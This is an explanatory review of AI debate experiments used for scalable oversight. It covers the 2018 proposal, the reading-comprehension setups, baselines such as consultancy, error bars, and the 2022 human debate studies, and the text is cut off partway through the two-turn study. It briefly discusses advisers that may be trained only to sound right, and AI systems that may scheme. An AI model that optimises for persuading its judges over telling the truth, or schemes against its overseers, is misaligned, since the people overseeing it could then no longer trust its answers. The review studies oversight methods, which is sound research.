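# Null and mixed results in AI debate experiments on reading-comprehension and closed question-answering tasks

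## What a debate experiment measures

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a supervisor accurately judge or train an AI system that knows more or reasons better than the supervisor does. Two copies of the system argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Since 2022, several groups have run such debates to test whether judges do better with them than without. Some judges did better, while others did no better or improved only on certain kinds of question or when compared with certain baselines. The experiments nearly always measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer known to be correct. An accuracy of 75% means little by itself, because guessing between two answers would score 50% on average and the same judge might have scored 75% without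 a debate.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people rate its outputs, which works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Debate was meant for cases where they can't. In the proposed game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent improves by playing against a copy of itself, as Go programs do. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

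The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of argument until they reach a statement that the judge can assess correctly, and the debater with no good reply left loses. The judge never surveys all the facts about both places.

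An analogy from complexity theory supports the intuition. In the analogy, a fast checking program H that returns yes or no replaces the human. If one agent supplies an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the method settles questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further round adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the method can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, so in principle a weak checker could oversee far stronger agents, provided that both agents play optimally. Irving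 and colleagues presented this only as an analogy. Among other concerns, they noted that a judge may keep a false belief whatever the opponent argues, or may not understand the exchange.

Experiments usually differ from the 2018 debate proposal in two ways. In the proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie; in most experiments, the researchers assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The theory also describes agents that have trained on the judge's verdicts until neither can improve, whereas most of the studies are inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them on the verdicts. A null result from an inference-only study is evidence about prompted debaters and only indirect evidence about trained ones.

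Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Two debaters, both programs, saw a digit, and one had to argue for a false label. The judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one per turn. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest debater's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false label in advance.

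### Why reading comprehension

The MNIST players had an advantage over the judge because they had seen the picture, not because they were better at recognising digits. Irving and colleagues explained that they substituted extra knowledge for greater skill because most AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people. An experimenter could not easily find debaters who think better than the judge, but could easily arrange for debaters who know more. Researchers who moved on to debates in natural language did the same, but hid a text from the judge instead of a picture.

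Long texts suit debate experiments because they meet two needs that rarely go together: questions with known answers, so that the judge can be scored, and a judge who cannot find those answers alone. Anyone who reads a 5,000-word story can answer questions about it, and someone who has not read it can serve as the non-expert. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) treated long texts as a case study for questions that people cannot readily check, and allowed its human judges only 90 seconds with the text. Fiction also keeps judges from falling back on general knowledge. In the human debates collected for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges wrote down how likely they thought each answer was before reading any argument, and in 91% of the debates they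 put the probability between 45% and 55%.

Most of the hidden-text studies draw on one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), for which hired writers read whole texts and wrote four-option questions about them. The dataset has 6,737 questions on 381 texts averaging 5,159 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). About three quarters of the questions concern stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. To find out which questions need more than skimming, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text for each question and another five seconds to answer. The 3,360 questions that most of them got wrong form the HARD subset. The majority vote of readers with unlimited time was correct on 93.5% of a sample of the full dataset and on 89.1% of its HARD questions, so even a judge who can see the whole text may fall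 well short of 100%.

A debate between two sides needs two answers, so experimenters keep only one of the three wrong options. Pang and colleagues had asked their untimed readers to name the best "distractor", the wrong option most likely to tempt a reader, and Michael and colleagues paired the correct answer with the option that received the most votes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, an evaluation on nine tasks, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) generally drew the wrong option at random for multiple-choice datasets. A random wrong option is easier to dismiss on average, which should raise the score of an unaided judge and leave less room for a debate to improve it.

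The debaters also need a way to prove what the text contains. Without one, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Irving and colleagues had noted that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin stays covered. Later experimenters therefore let debaters quote passages and used a program to check each quote against the source, so the judge knew which quotes were verified.

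### Two kinds of gap between debaters and judge

Hiding a text from the judge creates an information asymmetry, since only the debaters can see the source. People who work on scalable oversight worry at least as much about a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason better or know more. The judge needs different help from a debate in each case, as two invented examples show.

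In a hidden-passage task, which Kenton and colleagues call "extractive", the debaters have read a passage that the judge has not. For example, the passage might be a story about a mechanic named Oren who leaves an orbital station, and the question might be whether he left because he feared the captain or to protect his sister. The judge starts with only the question and can't answer it by reasoning alone, but a single verified line in which Oren counts the rations his sister will need may be enough to settle it.

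A closed task has a question and answer options but no source text. Suppose a bag holds three red and two blue marbles, and someone draws two without putting the first back. The judge must decide the probability that both are red. One debater argues for 3/10 and the other for 9/25. The judge has all the information and could work out the answer alone, so a debate helps here only if a debater makes the judge see that 9/25 comes from treating the second draw as though the first marble were back in the bag.

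Better judging in a hidden-passage experiment may therefore come more from debaters passing on information than from debaters refuting lies. A judge who learns something from the quotes will improve even if the debaters ignore each other. A closed task has no quotes, so any improvement has to come from the arguments or from knowledge that the debaters state and the judge finds credible. This is closer to the situation the 2018 proposal was meant to address, but such an improvement is harder to produce.

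Khan and colleagues came as close as anyone in the field has to a pure information asymmetry. Their judges lacked the text but were, as they described it, "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. Other experiments mix the two gaps. Kenton and colleagues often hid the text from a judge that was also the weaker model. They also used GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in two forms. The original form was a closed task, and the other was a hidden-passage task in which the debaters received an expert's written explanation of the answer.

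### What debate has to beat

The **unaided baseline** is the judge's accuracy from the question and answer options alone. Papers call it "naive", "blind" or "QA without article". On a hidden-passage task about fiction, it should be near 50%. Almost any honest quotation will beat that, so a debate that doesn't has failed badly. On a closed task, the baseline is harder to beat because the judge already has everything needed to answer. Beating it means the debate added something to the judge's own thinking.

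The **full-text baseline** ("expert" or "QA with article") is the judge's accuracy with the whole source in view. It exists only for hidden-passage tasks. To match it, a debate would have to condense thousands of words into a few quotes and arguments without misleading the judge. Beating it is a demanding standard, because the debate would have to make the judge better at reading.

In **consultancy**, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the adviser. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings. If raters can't tell true from false, this training may produce a system that only sounds right. They doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge would see as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. If judges are more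 accurate in debate than in consultancy, this shows that an opponent protects them from a misleading adviser.

Debate can beat consultancy without making the judge more accurate than she would be alone. In consultancy the adviser is wrong half the time, so the judge's accuracy is the average of her accuracy with a right adviser and with a wrong one. A judge who believes every adviser scores 50%. Suppose a judge gets 65% of a set of closed questions right alone. With advisers she scores 90% when the adviser is right and 20% when the adviser is wrong, which averages to 55%. If she scores 65% with debates, debate beats consultancy by ten points but does not improve on her unaided score. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In their view, strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the unaided baseline and, on hidden-passage tasks,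 a score at least equal to the full-text baseline.

**Open consultancy** lets the adviser choose which answer to argue for. Roger (2024) named the protocol in *Open consultancy* and argued that it can work even with AI systems that may be scheming, as long as they are trained to make their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. It can be a much harder baseline for debate to beat than ordinary consultancy. If the adviser picks the right answer on 85% of questions, a judge who always agrees scores 85% without evaluating the arguments, which is better than a debate judge who scores 80%. But the judge who always agrees is wrong whenever the adviser is wrong, and those are the errors oversight is meant to catch. A comparison with open consultancy therefore also needs to report the judge's accuracy on the questions that the stronger system gets wrong.

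Some studies also test whether judges grow more accurate as the debaters grow more skilled, and measure that skill with Elo ratings. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarizes a debater's wins and losses in one number. It measures how often the debater persuades the judge, whether or not the answer is true. Under the formula of Khan and colleagues, a debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), or about 64% of the time with a 100-point lead. Kenton and colleagues divide by 500 instead of 400, so the same lead implies a different win probability in their study.

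### How to read a null result

Every accuracy in this literature is an estimate from a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to measure this uncertainty. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 82%. Pooling their five closed tasks gives 640 questions and narrows the interval to about plus or minus 3.4 points, but a gain on one task and a loss on another can then cancel.

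The relevant interval is for the difference between two conditions, which is wider than the interval for either condition alone unless the experimenters use the same questions in both. Suppose a judge answers 90 of 128 questions correctly alone and 96 of 128 correctly after a debate, a gain of 4.7 points. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −6 to +16. If they came from the same set, only the questions on which the two conditions disagree would contribute to the difference. If the debate corrected 14 wrong answers and changed 8 right answers to wrong ones, the interval would shrink to about −2 to +12. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard in both conditions and others being easy in both. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

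Even the paired result is not significant at the usual 5% level, because the interval includes zero, but this does not show that debate had no effect. The data are compatible with a small loss, no change, or a gain of 12 points, which would be a large success for any oversight method. Miller's formula can be used before an experiment to estimate the smallest effect it can reliably detect. With this rate of disagreement between the conditions, 128 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 10 points, and smaller gains will often be missed. With 640 questions, the same chance applies to a gain of between 4 and 5 points. Miller's example, which makes different assumptions about the scores, needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

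Debates add their own noise because the same two models argue differently each time they debate the same question. Averaging scores over several debates per question reduces this noise. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Reported error bars can also be too narrow. QuALITY has up to 20 questions on one text, and a judge or debater who misunderstands the story may get several of them wrong together, so the questions provide less information than 20 unrelated ones would. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real evaluations, the standard error tripled on one reading-comprehension dataset but rose by only a tenth on another. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual error-bar formula for samples below a few hundred questions, because the normal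 approximation it relies on becomes unreliable, and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited frequentist ones. The figures above for 128 questions are best treated as rough. These cautions apply equally to positive results, since an interval that is too narrow can make a chance gain look real.

To support the stronger claim that debate makes no meaningful difference, researchers would have to state beforehand how small a difference they consider negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests in another area of model evaluation. An interval of plus or minus 7 points is too wide for such a test to rule out an effect of 5 points.

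Even a precise null result may not show that debate is ineffective. If a judge scores 90% alone and 92% with the full text, debate has little room to help. Debaters may also argue badly, or judges may lack the time or ability to follow them. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from the arguments in their experiment but did not treat this as strong evidence against debate, partly because their writers had composed the opposing arguments independently, so neither side answered the other.

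## Single-turn debates written and judged by people, 2022

In a single-turn debate, each side writes one argument without seeing the other's, and a judge picks a winner. Parrish and colleagues tested this format with people in every role. They hoped eventually to train language models to explain their answers and cite evidence, and they needed to know whether such explanations help readers who cannot easily check them. The written arguments did not help, but the quotations that came with them did, which makes the result harder to classify than the paper's title suggests.

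### Writing the arguments

The team took passages and questions from a draft of QuALITY and cut each question down to two options. A wrong option qualified if at least three of the five readers in QuALITY's speed test had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. The team dropped questions that had no qualifying wrong option. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both criteria.

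The team recruited writers on the freelancing site Upwork, where 112 people applied. It gave 26 of them a paid trial and hired the best 14. For each question, a writer who had read the passage argued for one of the two options, and each writer defended correct and wrong options about equally often overall. An argument could run to 500 characters and included one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each, which the writer highlighted in the passage. The snippets were therefore real quotations, but writers could take them out of context. The team released a dataset of 2,944 arguments, or 1,472 opposing pairs, on 112 passages.

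Writers earned $18 per passage and a bonus whenever a judge in a separate pilot group chose the option they had argued for. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct option and 50 cents for a wrong one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. The team did not tell writers which option was correct, but someone who has just read the passage will usually know. If judges are right 70% of the time, writers earn an average of 15 cents per judge for a wrong option and 7 cents for a correct one, so they had a strong incentive to argue well for wrong options.

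### Judging in 90 seconds

The judges in the main experiment were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had scored above 90% on a test with short passages. Judges could study the question and both options for as long as they liked before pressing a button that opened the whole passage and started a 90-second timer. When the time ran out, the passage disappeared and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. They learned immediately whether they were right.

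Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Passage only (P).** The judge had the text and nothing else.
- **Passage and snippets (PS).** The judge also saw the quotations that the two writers had picked, grouped by the option they supported. Clicking on a snippet scrolled to its place in the passage and highlighted it there.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments (PSA).** The judge saw all of this and the two written arguments.

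Workers rotated through the conditions and never judged the same question in more than one. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

The P condition lies between the unaided baseline and the full-text baseline. With 90 seconds to skim and search, workers got about two thirds of the questions right. The debate had to improve on the accuracy of people who could already check some claims themselves.

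Judges earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or $16.40 an hour at 65% accuracy and 90 seconds per task. The team kept the base pay low to discourage guessing, but this could not have prevented it alone, because someone who flipped a coin would average 35 cents a task against 41 cents for the 65% worker and would finish much sooner. So about one task in ten was a catch trial, an easy question used to identify workers who were not trying. In P, a quick word search would answer it. In PS and PSA, the wrong option came with snippets or an argument from a different question. The team barred the 6.2% of workers who scored below 60% on catch trials after doing at least five in one condition. Among workers who had done at least five, the median score was 88.9%, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the missing effect.

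### An example: the humble spaceman

One question from the study is what clearly showed Si Pond's humbleness in Mack Reynolds's 1963 story *Spaceman on a Spree*. Si, the last trained space pilot, retires after a banquet and goes to celebrate in the Kudos Room, a hotel bar known for its famous guests, where a woman recognises him. The correct option is that he did not realise he would be considered a celebrity there, and the wrong option is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

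The writer for the correct option argued that Si idealises the bar, seems taken aback when Natalie recognises him, and plays down his status. The writer for the wrong option argued that people in Si's profession expected a high standard of living and valued signs of prestige, whereas Si has no use for gold watches and wants only enough money to live on. Each writer supplied three genuine quotations. In those for the wrong option, Si decides that a small income now is better than more trips for a larger one, and wishes for a more tangible reward than a watch.

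Both arguments go further than the text supports. Si is "disconcerted" in the bar, but by the sudden change in Natalie's manner. The snippet leaves out her cold remark to the bartender, a moment earlier, that the place was supposed to be exclusive. None of the other argument's three quotations describes how Si behaves at the banquet. In Reynolds's story, he makes a halting little speech there while grinning inwardly, because his employers no longer have any hold over him. He is not indifferent to prestige either. Before going out, he carefully attaches his space pin to his lapel, reasoning that a bit of prestige never hurt anyone on a night out.

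A judge with 90 seconds could find both scenes by searching for "banquet" and "Kudos". The lapel pin is much harder to find without knowing that it matters. An opponent who had read the argument about prestige could have pointed to the pin in one sentence, but the single-turn format did not allow replies.

The example also suggests how an argument could undo some of a snippet's benefit. Someone who sees only the quotations for the wrong option may notice that they are about money, not the banquet. The written argument obscures this mismatch by equating modest wants with humble behaviour.

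### The accuracies

Parrish and colleagues broke down judge accuracy by how the wrong option had qualified:

| Wrong option chosen because of | P | PS | PSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy in all three groups, by 3.8 to 9.8 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it in all three, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The condition with snippets but no arguments (PS) also scored highest, and the one with neither (P) lowest, when the team counted the questions that at least two of the three workers, or all three, got right.

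Parrish and colleagues gave no significance test for this comparison, but the size of the released dataset allows a rough estimate. Half of the 1,472 questions, with three answers each, gives about 2,200 answers per condition in the first row. The 95% interval for a difference between two conditions would be about ±2.6 points if all those answers were independent, and about ±4.6 points if the three workers on a question always agreed. The true margin should be between these, or a little lower because all conditions used the same questions. The 5.3-point gain from snippets is larger than either margin. The 1.6-point loss from adding arguments is smaller than both, so it is weak evidence that arguments do harm. The 3.7-point advantage of PSA over P is between the two margins, so it may or may not be significant.

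The wrong options in the last row had tempted careful readers but had not fooled most hurried ones, so Parrish and colleagues expected judges with little time to find these questions easier than the others. Judges in P found them the hardest, and the team had no convincing explanation. Adding arguments to the snippets also lowered accuracy the most in this row, by 4.6 points, perhaps because writers may find more to say for an option that a careful reader takes seriously. Parrish and colleagues doubted that better wrong arguments explained the low scores, since accuracy was low even in P. This group is also smaller than the first, so chance could easily have exaggerated the drop.

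### Does single-turn debate really not help?

Whether the title is right depends on which condition counts as "no debate". PS is the proper comparison for isolating the effect of the written arguments, and the arguments did not improve accuracy over it. Parrish and colleagues stated this narrower finding in their abstract and also reported there that snippets did improve accuracy.

Two writers on opposite sides picked the snippets in PS, each with a bonus for winning, so a judge in PS was already deciding a debate made up entirely of quotations. Similarly, the debaters in the MNIST experiment of Irving and colleagues only revealed pixels. If competitive selection of evidence counts as part of debate, the relevant comparison is between PSA and P. PSA was 3.7, 1.0 and 5.2 points better in the three groups. Since the first group holds about half the questions, the overall gain is between 2 and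 5 points, however the rest are split between the other two. That gain is small but not zero, and close to the limit of what this sample could detect. It would probably have been larger without the prose.

The experiment does not show that rivalry between the writers caused the gain. Snippets picked by a single neutral reader or a search program might have helped just as much, but the experiment did not test either. No judge saw arguments without snippets, so the results also do not show whether arguments help someone who has no quotations.

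The snippets may have helped mainly by showing judges where to look in the story. The median judge took 69 seconds in P and only 54 in PS, presumably because a click led straight to a relevant scene. That is useful to a hurried reader, but it has little to do with the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The help was also limited, since judges in PS still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, on stories that people with unlimited time understand well.

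### What judges did with the arguments

The median time in PSA was 57 seconds, three more than in PS. Most people would need well over half a minute to read two arguments near the 500-character limit, so many judges must have skimmed or skipped the arguments, or spent less time on the passage and snippets.

A follow-up survey supports the second possibility for some judges. Parrish and colleagues invited the 102 workers who had completed at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had mistrusted them and either ignored them from the start or given up on them partway through, and 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Judges who said they read the arguments were not significantly more accurate in PSA than judges who said they ignored them. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both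 PS and PSA. Diligent workers may be more likely to read snippets, so the survey cannot establish what caused the difference, but its results are consistent with the main result.

Judges had reason to mistrust the arguments, because one of the two on every question defended a wrong answer, and judges could see from the instant feedback how often a convincing argument had misled them. Parrish and colleagues had not intended anyone to respond by ignoring both sides, and they wondered whether a method that deliberately shows people misleading information is flawed from the start. They countered that question-answering systems already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when users have no warning.

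Judges also favored options with longer arguments and more snippets. Compared with how often workers chose the same option in P, every ten extra words in an argument raised the option's share of votes in PSA by about 1.2 percentage points. Each additional snippet raised it by 4.2 points in PSA and 2.8 points in PS. All three effects were statistically significant. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so judges' preference for longer arguments did not improve accuracy. The effect of length is small under a 500-character cap, but training a model on judges' verdicts would still reward longer arguments.

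Judges became more accurate with practice, but they did not learn to get more out of the arguments. Among workers who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four points from the first ten tasks to the last ten, with similar gains in all three conditions. Workers who did well with the passage alone also tended to do well in PSA (a correlation of 0.43), probably because some people were better at searching a story quickly, with or without help.

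### Time, task and the missing rebuttal

Giving judges more time hardly changed their accuracy in the pilot, although workers in the pilot group complained that 90 seconds was too short to weigh two arguments against a 5,000-word story. The pilot began with a limit of 60 seconds, and several judges in the PSA condition said they could not finish the arguments. The team raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next round and to 120 seconds for half of the round after that. The small improvement appeared mostly in the P condition, and judges with 120 seconds generally did slightly worse than judges with 90.

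This makes it unlikely that another half minute would have made the arguments helpful, but it provides little evidence about how unhurried judges would perform. When Pang and colleagues validated QuALITY, workers needed 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer its 20 questions, so the pilot tested only a narrow range of very short time limits. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that the limit was artificial and that even 120 seconds might be too little.

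They also presented the work as a case study of one kind of task. Questions like the one about Si depend on how readers interpret a character, and two readers can agree on every quotation but disagree about what it implies. An honest debater might have firmer facts to cite in a dispute over a technical claim, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against this.

To explain the null result, Parrish and colleagues gave most weight to the lack of rebuttal, since the honest writer never saw the false argument that needed refuting. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also casts doubt on this explanation, because judges of debates between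 trained language models were as accurate after one turn as after two. Their accuracy in one-turn debates still rose as the debaters became more skilled, so a single round of arguments can help a judge even when neither side replies to the other.

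## Adding counter-arguments: the two-turn experiment, 2022

The lack of replies was the easiest explanation to test, because the team already had the opposing arguments and needed only people to answer them. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post introducing the single-turn study, Bowman (2022) named multi-turn debate as his group's immediate next step. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate in 2018, commented on the post that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he thought, that would be a significant update about debate or about human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates on a short story, also guessed that the single-turn format had failed for lack of depth.

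Six months later, Parrish and colleagues published the two-turn study, in which a writer answered each of the original arguments, but this again did not help the judges.

### Writing the replies

The team hired new writers on Upwork, ten according to the paper's main text and twelve according to its appendix. For each question, a writer with access to the passage saw both options and both existing arguments, then wrote a counter-argument to one of the arguments. The team told writers to attack that argument, not to make a new case for the other option. Adding snippets was optional.

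As before, writers earned bonuses based on the responses of a pilot group of judges. A writer on the correct side received 20 cents for each judge who chose the correct option. A writer on the wrong side received 75 cents for each judge who either chose the wrong option or abstained.

One question from the study concerns an alien ship carrying a group of people to its masters. In the correct option, the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed. The wrong option adds that the masters are bounty hunters hunting the passengers. The original argument for the wrong option was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The reply to the argument for the correct option was that the argument deceptively hid the masters' ill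 intent, and that they were likely bounty hunters "from context clues".

The quotation about questioning and examining is the kind of help a second round should provide, but the rebuttal gave a judge with the story on screen little new information. The original argument for the correct option had already stated that bounty hunters never appear, and the judge could check this by searching for one word.

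### Selecting the judges

Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges from 144 applicants, giving priority to people such as teachers, writers and lawyers. In the pilot, each judge answered a question three times: after the first round of material, after the second, and after up to five minutes with the passage. Some judges saw arguments and snippets, while others saw only snippets. Because the passage stayed hidden until the third answer, the first two answers were in effect a small hidden-passage experiment. The team reported how long judges took to give those two answers but not how often they were right.

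The two-turn experiment kept the 16 judges who did best once they could see the passage. This favored people who are good at finding answers in a text, who may need arguments least.

In the main experiment, judges had the passage from the start. They made one judgment after seeing the original material and another after seeing the replies, with up to five minutes for each. As in the single-turn study, one condition included the written arguments (PSA) and the other only the passage and snippets (PS). The team set the five-minute limit by adding two 75th-percentile times for the selected judges in the pilot, 101 seconds to judge the first arguments and 195 seconds to judge with the passage. Bowman put a full reading at about 20 minutes, so a judge who used all ten minutes could read roughly half of a story.

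### Paying people to abstain

Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with three levels of confidence for each option and abstention in the middle. An overseer who can say "I don't know" may avoid acting on a bad answer, so the team wanted to see whether arguments affected this ability. The team used two payment schemes.

Under the first, a judge earned 15 cents for abstaining. Moving the slider one notch earned 30 cents if the judge was right and cost 5 cents if wrong. A judge who was 60% sure could expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 cents from a cautious answer, 1 cent more than from abstaining. Moving the slider all the way earned 60 cents if the judge was right and cost 60 cents if wrong, so it was the best choice once the judge was at least about 70% sure.

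Judges were more confident than the team had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The second scheme raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents, while a cautious answer now earned 35 cents if right and lost 17 if wrong. A cautious answer was therefore worth an average of 19.4 cents at 70% certainty and 22 cents at 75%. Judges earned the most on average if they abstained unless they were about 75% sure, and used the end of the slider only above about 85%.

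The team also reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. The payments changed at the same time as judges got this reminder and gained experience, so a difference between the two payment schemes may have several causes. The comparison between judging with and without arguments does not have this problem.

### The results

The last column leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were right.

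| Incentive to abstain | Material | Judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | Snippets only | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weaker | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Weaker | Snippets only | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weaker | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
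| Stronger | Snippets only | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Stronger | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Stronger | Snippets only | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Stronger | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the weaker incentive, judges without arguments answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% incorrectly, so they were right on about 81% of the questions they answered. With arguments, the figure was about 78%. This gap of roughly three points disappeared under the stronger incentive.

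The most direct measure of the counter-arguments' effect is the change in accuracy from the first judgment to the second. Among judges who read the counter-arguments, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points under the weaker incentive and rose by 4.1 points under the stronger one. In the snippets-only condition, it did not change under the weaker incentive and rose by 3.4 points under the stronger one. The differences between the two conditions, −0.6 and +0.7 points, are the effect of the counter-arguments' text. Most of the improvement under the stronger incentive must have come from something both conditions shared, such as the additional quotations or more time with the story.

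### Few judges, wide uncertainty

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which checks whether changing the condition moves the judges' scores consistently in one direction. Each judge worked in all eight combinations of material, judgment and payment scheme. When the researchers excluded abstentions, none of the three factors, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on accuracy. Payment had a significant effect only when they counted abstentions as errors, which is unsurprising because the second scheme rewarded abstaining.

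The small effects in the table explain much of this result. Averaged over the other factors, arguments lowered accuracy among answered questions by about 1.7 points, and the second judgment was only about 0.2 points more accurate than the first. Effects this small would be hard to detect unless they were very uniform across judges.

The panel was also small. One of the reported test statistics has 12 degrees of freedom, which implies that the analysis covered 13 judges, not 16. With 13 judges, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if it is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the judges' individual effects. If the effect of arguments on accuracy varied across judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the experiment could reliably detect an average gain or loss of about 7 points but would usually miss one of 3. Brysbaert (2019),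 in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends more than 50 participants for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a common size in psychology. Thirteen would detect an effect of that size about one time in four. Having each judge answer more questions reduces the noise in each judge's score, but it can't show how other judges would differ.

Small panels are common in this kind of research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language-technology research, found that most human evaluation designs had too few items or raters to detect small effects.

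The two-turn result also adds less to the single-turn result than it might seem. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) warn that two non-significant findings together do not establish that an effect is absent, because almost any null result will "replicate" if samples are small enough. The better evidence against a large benefit is that none of the four comparisons in the table favors the arguments, although the same judges produced all four.

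### Confident errors

Under the weaker incentive, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who did not. Under the stronger incentive, they were slightly less likely to be confident, whether right or wrong. Parrish and colleagues suggested that arguments may do more harm when stakes are low and have no effect when stakes are higher. Their analysis does not firmly support this, because they found no significant interaction between arguments and payment. According to Brysbaert, studies of interactions can need 100 participants or more.

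If the pattern is real, the payment schemes may explain it. Under the first scheme, anyone at least 70% sure did best by choosing the end of the slider, so a "confident" error could come from a judge with considerable doubts. Under the second, the same judge should have abstained. The second judgments fit this account. With arguments, the stronger incentive reduced right answers by 7.5 points and wrong ones by 7.4, compared with 8.1 and 3.8 without arguments. Judges may have chosen some wrong answers for weak reasons the arguments gave them, then abstained when that paid better.

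Bowman had said he wanted to know whether debate tends to "fail gracefully", so that every outcome is either correct or a draw. It did not in this experiment, since judges who had read both rounds and were paid to abstain when unsure still gave a wrong answer on 13.3% of the questions.

### Were the debaters too weak?

A null result could reflect bad arguments, so the team checked the quality of the ones it had used. Two raters read each of four randomly chosen passages and scored the arguments and counter-arguments from 1 to 10. They compared each one with the best argument they could think of for the same option, so that a skilful defense of a wrong answer could still score highly. The original arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and the counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The raters also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and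 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

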